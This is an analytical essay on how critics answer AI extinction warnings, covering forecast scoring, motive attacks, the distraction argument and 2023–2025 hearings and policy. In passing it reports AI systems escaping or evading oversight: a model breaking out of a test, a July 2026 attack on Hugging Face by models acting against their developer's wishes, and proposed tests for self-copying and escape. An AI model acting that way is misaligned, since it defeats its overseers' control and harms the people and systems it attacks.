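Many of the AI predictions that critics reject have not failed yet. ARCHES quotes a 2016 survey that asked machine-learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. The nine years ended in 2025 without such machines, an outcome to which the researchers had given a 90% chance. Someone who had predicted a 1% chance of such machines would have given that outcome 99%, so it is only weak evidence that the lower forecast was better. The 45-year period doesn't end until 2061.

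In the worked example, the minister has no reason to trust the campaigner less before the outcome of the forecast is known. The forecast has a 36% chance of failing, which would lower the probability that the campaigner is reliable to 33%, and a 64% chance of succeeding, which would raise it to 75%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these probabilities average to the original 60%.

A good argument against the forecast can justify trusting the campaigner less before the forecast is tested. If a critic persuades the minister that the forecast has an 80% chance of failing, the campaigner's reliability becomes (0.8 × 33%) + (0.2 × 75%), or about 42%. Belief in the pathogen hazard then falls to 33%, close to the 30% that follows an actual failure. But this loss of trust is justified only to the extent that the critic's argument is sound. If the forecast comes true, the minister has to reverse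 it, and belief in the pathogen hazard would rise to 50%.

Extinction forecasts are unusually hard to score because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one. But forecasters can still make checkable predictions about intermediate steps, such as when models will be able to evade oversight. A warning with neither dates nor intermediate steps can't be proven wrong, so listeners can reasonably give it less weight. Sceptics should be judged by the same standard, and anyone who predicted in 2025 that AI progress was about to stall should lose credibility.

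Stating a probability helped in the road-salting experiment, and it might also protect the reputation of people who warn about AI. But the experiment's probabilities came from weather models that forecasters can check against thousands of past nights. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a made-up percentage could damage trust more than saying "we don't know".

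### When a warner's motives are evidence

Some critics question warners' interests rather than their record. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win favourable regulation, and lawmakers again questioned warners' self-interest in September 2026. Members of the public can be just as suspicious of weather forecasters. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 35.2% described a warning given without good cause, and some said forecasters had lied to them.

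A motive is a fair reason to discount a warning when it would lead someone to give the warning whether or not the danger was real. Suppose a minister believes there is a 20% chance that a hazard is real. If a disinterested expert would warn of it 90% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, the expert's warning should raise the minister's estimate to 69%. But suppose the warning comes from the head of an AI company who wants a licensing rule that would keep out smaller rivals, and who would give it 90% of the time if the hazard is real and 80% of the time if it isn't. That warning should raise the estimate only to 22%, so the minister can reasonably give it almost no weight, but has no reason to go below 20%.

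A source's interests can also make its warning more credible. A company that admits its own model broke out of a test risks lawsuits and lost customers. If it would admit a real escape 30% of the time and report one that never happened 1% of the time, its admission would raise a reader's belief in the escape from 20% to 88%. A critic could argue that false admissions are more likely than this because companies like to advertise how powerful their models are, but the critic would need to explain why the publicity is worth the lawsuits.

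Critics therefore need to say what the warner gains and how the warning produces that gain. The accusation that someone wants attention could be made against almost everyone who speaks in public, including the critics. The same standard applies to people who offer reassurance. An investor who would lose money from new safety rules has a reason to call AI harmless whether or not it is.

Someone's motives matter most when listeners have to take their word, for example about a test on a model that nobody outside the company can use. Motives matter much less once outsiders can repeat the test. They also matter less when people with opposing interests reach the same view independently. Thousands of signatures on an open letter are weak evidence if the signatories all relied on the same few arguments.

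Whether biased people raise more false alarms is a factual question. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur examined 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, about technologies such as DDT, fluoridation and birth control pills, for early signs that separated the true warnings from the false ones. The signs he considered included the biases of each warning's main sponsors, its original source and the type of media coverage. He had 30 to 50 years of hindsight, but most warnings about advanced AI are too recent for such a comparison. A critic who says that people with a stake in AI usually exaggerate its dangers is therefore guessing.

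## The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Many critics who want less talk of human extinction also want more action on AI. Their distraction argument is that warnings about a future catastrophe use up attention and money that should go to harms people already suffer. Its best-known statement is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

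### Who makes the argument, and how

The *Nature* editors gave two reasons for this claim, which Swoboda and colleagues summarise. The first is that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Timnit Gebru similarly charged that the extinction narrative is a diversion. In 2024, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a simpler argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. She thought it very unlikely that AI would destroy humanity, and said that focusing entirely on the idea takes attention away from things that matter now.

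In the *Noema* essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain that attention might run short because governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can't study every danger, and people tend to worry about whatever others are worrying about. They also claim that making extinction a priority may hinder work on known harms, but that work on known harms does not hinder the prevention of extinction. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it could also protect monopolies and make models harder to inspect. They accept that some rules serve both purposes, such as keeping AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

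In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in AI development. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), an essay in The Intercept, called talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for avoiding known harms. Lennard found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Polls reported by Fortune (2026) support part of this, since opposition to data centres first became a majority view in February and March. But we can't tell from the timing why the executives spoke. To show that their warnings distracted anyone, a critic would need evidence that the opposition weakened afterwards.

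People who make this argument name different harms that the public is being distracted from. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), names environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. David Marcus, a columnist on the political right, is concerned about social media addiction and algorithmic bias in *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems* (2026). In Mills's *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick says that we should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that governments also need policies to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. "Present harms" therefore also covers several distinct problems, and extinction warnings could draw attention away from one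 of them without reducing attention to the others.

### Sorting risks into real and speculative

The distraction argument differs from wholesale dismissal because the people who make it reject or play down one scenario to get action on others. A sincere proponent would be pleased if a minister stopped talking about superintelligence and passed a law on biased hiring software.

People who say extinction warnings distract from present harms can conflate distinct risks if they sort them all into "real" and "speculative". Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, contrasted risks that are "real and here now" with those in "a science fiction future". That contrast conflates whether a harm has already happened with whether it is likely. An AI-assisted pandemic has not happened and doesn't require superintelligence, but people can easily class it as science fiction because it is often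 discussed as a route to extinction.

Richards and colleagues avoid this mistake in one part of their essay but come close to it in another. They call mass death from the misuse of ordinary AI "a real possibility", but their list of the "real risks" that should be our focus covers surveillance, job disruption, concentrated power, biased models, badly designed systems and manipulation, and omits pathogens. A minister who used the list as an agenda could drop the rule on pathogen testing without noticing that the essay contains no argument against it.

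Cyberattacks are easier to classify as present harms because criminals already carry them out. A House of Lords committee that warned against distraction counted them among near-term risks, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits both the present and speculative categories, because it was a real cyberattack in which AI systems acted against their developer's wishes. Anyone who classified all risks from uncontrolled AI as speculative in 2023 would have had to revise that classification after the attack.

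### The premises behind the argument

Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument formally. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. If both premises are true, talk of existential risk distracts from those harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

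| Claimed effect | Does it occur? | Does extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily. Investment could also pay for work on current problems |
| Executives dominate policy | Partly. Academics, politicians and campaigners are prominent too | Probably not. Tobacco and energy executives had similar influence | It could, if they push for self-regulation |
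| Companies frame the debate around the future | Little evidence. Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" | Probably not. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company restricted what staff could tell regulators about risks | Somewhat, if companies also play down current harms |
| Politicians focus on future AI | Mostly not. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes | No. The same governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

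On the second premise, they reply that attention is not always zero-sum, because interest in extinction can lead people to consider many other dangers. They grant that some trade-offs may exist. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data might greatly reduce present harms but do little to prevent extinction. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported.

Critics who make this claim have their strongest case on investment. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated the charge that investors put in billions more whenever people warn that AI will kill everyone. Marcus combines this distraction argument with a rejection of the extinction scenario, but he still takes many other AI risks seriously. Investors also had new products to be excited about, and the rise in funding alone isn't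 enough to separate the two causes. The evidence about politicians is weaker, because it comes mainly from one governor and one presidential order. Companies also have differing interests. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that current problems deserved our full attention.

The formal version also leaves out the simplest form of the argument, which is that attention is finite. Mitchell's complaint could be right even if none of the four effects occurred. It depends on whether extinction warnings increase the total attention that AI gets. Suppose a legislature holds four hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If the warnings raise the total to seven, with two on extinction, present harms get five hearings. If the total stays at four and two are on extinction, present harms get only two.

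### Whether a severe risk needs only a low probability

A warning might deserve attention even if it takes that attention from other problems. The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied to *Nature* within weeks, in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). In the published version, *Big bang, low bar* (2024), Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it.

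Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price suggests a much stricter limit for AI that threatens the whole species, based on airliners' record of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. A one-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people equals 800 expected deaths, so even that limit is not obviously strict enough. Price concludes that people who want to set extinction aside carry the heavier burden of proof, and that the *Nature* editors could not have met it.

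This reasoning seems to give weight even to absurd warnings, such as a stranger's claim that your next cup of tea will destroy the universe, because the size of the disaster outweighs any doubts. Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. They point out that if a disaster is infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh every ordinary problem. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make the same objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they also distrust the probabilities, which come from surveys of experts.

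Price answers that decision-makers should rely on experts to tell serious warnings from silly ones, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. One survey of machine-learning researchers found a median estimate of a 5% probability for outcomes as bad as extinction. Price also notes that nobody had large statistical trials to draw on before the *Challenger* launch.

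The second answer works for AI, but it makes the low bar unnecessary, because a 5% chance of extinction would deserve attention under any sensible rule. The first answer does limit which risks qualify, so the tea-drinker can ignore the stranger, but it helps less when experts disagree as sharply as they do about AI.

The size of the disaster also gives us no reason to adopt a restriction if we can't tell whether it would make extinction more or less likely, because the same potential loss counts both for and against it. Price's principle is therefore a good reply to calls to stop talking about extinction, but a weaker one to Richards and colleagues, who support some research on extinction and object only to making it a global priority. The principle also applies to an engineered pandemic, so it gives no reason to focus on superintelligence alone.

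*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a 2023 fast.ai essay, separately objects that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It argues that if the signatories of the one-sentence statement thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge to their consistency, but a danger that is years away can still need preparation now.

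### What extinction headlines do to people's concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

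One group of participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI, a second saw five about its immediate harms, and a third saw five about its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

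The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. An adjusted p-value, which corrects for the number of tests, usually counts as significant if it is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
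| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result suggests that extinction warnings distract from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment did not repeat this result, and its reported figures suggest any drop was no more than about 0.2 points. Every group in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

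They rated the two as about equal in impact, which is odd if one could end humanity. Some may have interpreted "significant" in a way that had little to do with the number of deaths.

This is good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make readers stop worrying about other dangers from AI. But participants could give every danger a high score, whereas legislators have limited time, and any they spend on superintelligence can't be spent on deepfakes. The experiments also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, so they couldn't show the effect of years of such coverage. Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise says that the result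 leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

In later work on campaign messages, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health. Extinction warnings may therefore not hold the public's attention for long, though they might still occupy politicians.

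### Attention in the news, in legislation and in funding

Extinction takes up less space in the news than critics of extinction warnings suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles on AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them, societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Environmental risks appeared in only 1.9%, so Bender has stronger grounds for complaint than most critics. A language model classified the articles and made many errors, and a count of articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20.

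*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides similar figures for legislation and policy. The researchers used a language model to classify 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposed and enacted laws. A document could mention several risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
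|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud and scams | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

Federal documents rarely mention jobs or the environment, but they rarely mention AI with its own goals either, so that scenario can't have taken up much space in them. This is weaker evidence against the distraction claim if "dangerous capabilities" counts as extinction talk. The documents also don't record how legislators spend their time. For example, Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat, an event that may never show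 up in a count of bills.

These totals also can't show what legislators would have done without the warnings. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* points out that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 left societal collapse out of their lists of AI risks, whereas the Commission's president adopted the language of extinction in September 2023. This is evidence that extinction joined the agenda, but not that it displaced present harms. Researchers could test for displacement by comparing the number of hearings and bills on, say, biased hiring software before and after each wave of warnings. They could also check whether present harms gained attention in 2025, as they should have if the distraction argument is right, because Brookings describes policymakers at that year's Paris summit moving away from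 existential risk.

The evidence on funding has the same gap. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This funding distracts from present AI harms only if some of it would otherwise have gone to reducing them. A donor whose main concern is extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics instead.

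## Hearings, reports and speeches from 2023 to 2025

Transcripts and speeches sometimes show how officials reason, which counts of articles and documents can't do. The best-known examples from 2023 to 2025 rarely include all three signs of wholesale dismissal: a rebuttal of one scenario, a conclusion that covers other risks, and a measure that was weakened or dropped as a result.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

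On May 16, 2023, a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Montgomery asked Congress for "different rules for different risks". She wanted it to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous uses. Senator Mazie Hirono replied that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. This is a problem for rules based on use, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't know what every customer will do with it. But a legislator can still judge the danger of election fraud separately from the danger of a rogue machine.

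Altman said the models that existed then didn't need a licensing agency, but the far more capable systems he expected later would. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should trigger a licence, Altman suggested the ability to influence people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents. A model could have either ability without being an AGI, so a senator who thought AGI was a fantasy still had a reason to consider the licence.

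The senators and Altman sometimes talked about different scenarios without noticing. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment and that Altman still hadn't said what it was. Altman replied that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world" in many different ways, but again didn't identify a scenario.

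Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, intentionally or not, to kill everyone. Although Kennedy had described dangerous people, one of Altman's proposals was a test for loss of control, which would check whether a model can copy itself and escape.

Thirteen senators asked questions in the first round. Four asked about elections, and others about jobs, song rights, privacy, children's safety and the power of a few large companies. Only Blumenthal and Kennedy mentioned the end of humanity. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, later read out his list of harms: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought it was appropriate that they had spent most of the time on current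 risks, but said the long-term ones needed attention too.

These senators mostly left extinction out, and none of them argued that it was unlikely, so their response was neither wholesale dismissal nor narrow rejection. At least two of them later took up the subject. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced systems for dangers including loss of control.

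### Pathogens and superhuman AI in July 2023

On July 25, 2023, the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei sorted the risks by timing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024). He said bias, loss of privacy and misinformation were already here. He expected misuse of systems that had become better at science and engineering to come next, and autonomous systems that might threaten humanity to come last.

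Amodei spent most of his opening statement on the middle group. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to find out whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The AI tools of the time could supply some of it, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to supply all of it within two to three years.

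Bengio divided severe risks by intention into those from people who use AI maliciously and those from AI systems that develop strategies at odds with human values. Russell called bias, disinformation, manipulation and unemployment well-recognised risks, but said he had spent most of the past decade on the problem of control. He compared it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and regretted it, because an AI system with a badly specified goal can do harm by achieving that goal.

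Blumenthal merged two risks that the witnesses had separated, people misusing AI and AI acting autonomously. In his opening remarks he said that people fixate on the "science fiction image" of an out-of-control machine that copies itself and perhaps creates pandemic viruses. Later he said that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away and might develop such a virus "on its own". But Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for people misusing AI. Amodei replied that truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not much longer, and Bengio said it could be a few years or a couple of decades.

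Blumenthal had therefore attached the nearer date to the more speculative danger. If superhuman AI failed to appear on his schedule, a listener might conclude that Amodei's warning about pathogens was wrong too. An opinion piece published by Fox News later accused Blumenthal of having "equated fiction with fact" at this hearing. The accusation had some basis in his remarks, but it does not refute the warning from Amodei, who had described tests of existing tools.

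The other senators had different priorities. Hawley's "true nightmare" was that a few corporations would control AI. He also asked about Taiwan's chip factories and Kenyan contractors who reportedly earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent material for ChatGPT. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake campaign videos and scammers who imitate a grandchild's voice. Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' income. Nobody rebutted the pathogen scenario or loss of control, so this hearing was also not an example of either kind of rejection.

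Amodei ended by proposing a single testing regime that would let Congress address the risks together but judge each one separately. It could start with one danger and add others later, with different tests for misinformation, pathogens and self-copying. A model could pass one test and fail another, and a senator who thought the self-copying test was silly would have no reason to drop the one for pathogens.

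### Obernolte's evil robots

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California with a graduate degree in AI, has for years drawn the same contrast between evil robots and more practical dangers. On the day of Altman's Senate hearing, Obernolte (2023) wrote in *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* that films and sensational news had made "evil robots with red laser eyes" a familiar danger. In *Foreign adversaries are going to develop AI for a competitive advantage*, a Fox News interview about an open letter on AI, he said that a surveillance state kept him up at night and such robots didn't. He told the Ripon Society, in *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that he worried about AI piecing together people's personal data. In WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024), he added disinformation, national security and cyber fraud to his list of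 serious issues. The Press Herald reports that he ranks practical problems like these above the "hypothetical notion of AI ending humanity".

In these remarks, Obernolte rejects only one scenario, and he mocks its weakest version without rebutting it. Altman's test was for software that copies itself, and Russell's Midas problem requires neither a robot body nor hostility towards people. Agreeing with Obernolte about robots is therefore no reason to dismiss either concern.

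His lists also don't mention engineered pathogens, unless he counts them under national security. But he later supported measures against catastrophic misuse, which suggests that his comments about robots weren't part of a wholesale dismissal. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In July he sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which he said would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk", as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

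The June draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The dispute is over how strong the remedy should be, since the draft acknowledges that the risks exist. Obernolte may have changed his mind between 2023 and 2026, or he may always have considered catastrophes and robots separate subjects.

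### The House of Lords report

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee separated the risks more carefully than anyone at the Senate hearings. In its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, the committee complained that the British government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, and it judged each level of danger separately.

| Level of risk | What it covers | The committee's judgement | What it wanted done |
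|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term | Cyberattacks, terrorism, child abuse material, disinformation | AI makes existing crimes easier | Faster work on countermeasures |
| Catastrophic | Thousands of deaths in Britain and tens of billions in damage | Not likely within three years, but possible | An assessment of how it could happen and of the warning signs |
| Existential | A threat to humanity's survival | Almost certainly not within three years, and very probably not within ten | Continued monitoring |

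The committee's catastrophic scenarios included the release of a biological or chemical agent, destructive cyber tools and the failure of critical infrastructure. None of these requires a superintelligence, so the committee could play down the risk of extinction without weakening its case for preparing for them. It also asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, because it thought relying on a few companies' voluntary promises would be naive.

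This is the clearest narrow rejection of the period. The committee did not reject existential risk outright, since it put a time limit on its judgement and told the government to keep watching the risk. The time limits also mean the judgements can be checked. The three years end in February 2027, and a catastrophe before then would count against the committee's forecast but would not prove anything about extinction.

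### Vance in Paris

On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He set aside the whole subject of safety without examining any part of it or rebutting any scenario in which AI causes a catastrophe. He then said that this didn't mean all safety concerns should go out the window.

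He was more specific about particular hazards. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and predicted that AI would make workers more productive without replacing them. He also said, reasonably, that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

Vance objected mainly to censorship. He complained about an AI system that had depicted George Washington as Black, and said that American AI must stay free of ideological bias. He supported stopping a predator from reaching a child online but opposed stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation, though both can be called "safety".

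Other critics can use this objection to conflate risks in the opposite direction from the usual one. They start with rules on bias or speech, reject them as censorship, and then reject anything else called "safety". A rule on pathogen testing could be lost this way, even though the superintelligence scenario plays no part in the argument. Russell and Blumenthal anticipated the problem in July 2023, when both said that labelling AI-made content must not lead to a "Ministry of Truth".

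The revocation of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already shown how this could happen. The long order covered safety tests, the screening of synthetic DNA, workers, civil rights and privacy. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, three weeks before the Paris speech. In his replacement order, he said he wanted to remove barriers to innovation and keep AI free from ideological bias. Neither reason is an argument against safety tests for models that might help make weapons, but the revocation also ended the requirement to report the results of such tests.

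Of these cases, this one comes closest in its effects to dismissing all the scenarios together, though nobody had rebutted a scenario to justify it. Harm to innovation is also a legitimate argument against a reporting rule. The administration later brought back some of the measures separately. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for screening orders of synthetic DNA and testing the most advanced models for national security risks.

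### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute around the time of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department changed the name of the American institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Hazard | Britain | United States |
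|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New team on criminal misuse | Not named in the announcement |
| Bias | Dropped as a focus | Not named, though new instructions to research partners in March had replaced fairness with reducing "ideological bias" |
| Loss of control | Kept in the research programme | Not named in the announcement |
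| Hidden flaws in foreign AI systems | Not named in the announcement | Added |

Although bias is a present harm, the British government said that the institute would not focus on it or on freedom of speech. The government did not argue that biased software was harmless. The institute continued to study loss of control, one of the most speculative hazards, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

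This gives some support to the claim that catastrophic risks crowd out present harms, because a public body chose to focus on catastrophic risks instead. But the name change doesn't show that extinction warnings caused that choice. Bias rules had become politically unpopular, especially in Washington, and the government could have assigned the work on bias to another regulator.

In the American case, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick merged safety with censorship in an official statement, saying that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet he told the renamed centre to evaluate risks to national security and to concentrate on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. He therefore rejected only one meaning of safety and kept the one concerned with national security.

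The word "demonstrable" could still exclude loss of control without anyone having to argue against it. In 2025 the evidence for that danger came mostly from laboratories, so a strict reader could say nobody had demonstrated it. The AI Action Plan partly addressed this a month later by proposing research on how to understand and control AI systems.

### David Sacks on the "Doomer narratives"

On August 9, 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". In the full post, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced under the title *David Sacks is correct*, he argued more narrowly against a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. He pointed out that the leading models performed about equally well, that companies kept overtaking one another, and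 that models were developing different specialities.

This is relevant evidence, because competitors should not have been able to catch up if one company's model had begun to improve itself at a runaway pace. But it doesn't show that a take-off can't start later, and Sacks accepted that the situation could change. It also doesn't rule out loss of control when several companies are about equally advanced. OpenAI had close competitors in July 2026 when the models it was testing attacked Hugging Face.

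On jobs, Sacks wrote that predictions of mass unemployment were "as overhyped as AGI itself". Although that wording links the two claims, he gave a separate reason for the one about jobs. He said AI models couldn't set their own objectives, and people still had to prompt them, check their output and repeat the process. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a company can still cut four jobs if it needs only one person to check work that five people used to do.

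*Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) contrasts the czar's claim with a survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The survey found a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoffs is weak evidence about the long run, and employers may not give their real reasons for layoffs.

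Sacks didn't mention pathogens or cyberattacks, and his argument against a take-off may make misuse look like a greater risk. He welcomed open models that offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, and quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan's view that many factions with similar models would balance one another. Such a balance would make it harder for a single AI to dominate everyone, but it would do little to stop a small group with a pathogen. Open models would also give more criminals access to good AI, as Bengio had warned the Senate in 2023, when he said that releasing dangerous systems openly lets in "all the bad actors".

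Sacks also did not propose abandoning any particular rule. His one warning about safety policy was that "Trust & Safety", the usual name for departments that moderate content, could become a tool of government censorship. He took one structural risk seriously, as he thought an alliance of corporate and state power was the most likely bad outcome from AI.

The post therefore makes a narrow argument against rapid take-off and a separate one about jobs, but its opening line claims too much. Axios, in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, kept to the narrow argument and took the main point to be that one model was unlikely to dominate all the others. Lichtenberg's report, however, presented the post as an argument that years of fearmongering about AI's malevolence had been deeply misguided. Someone who read only that report could think Sacks had answered warnings he never discussed.

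In November 2025 he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk to a few donors linked to effective altruism. As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

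This is a motive attack, but a broader one than most, because it blames distrust of AI in general on a campaign about extinction. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the donors talk about. If he is right, exposing the donors would not address most people's worries.

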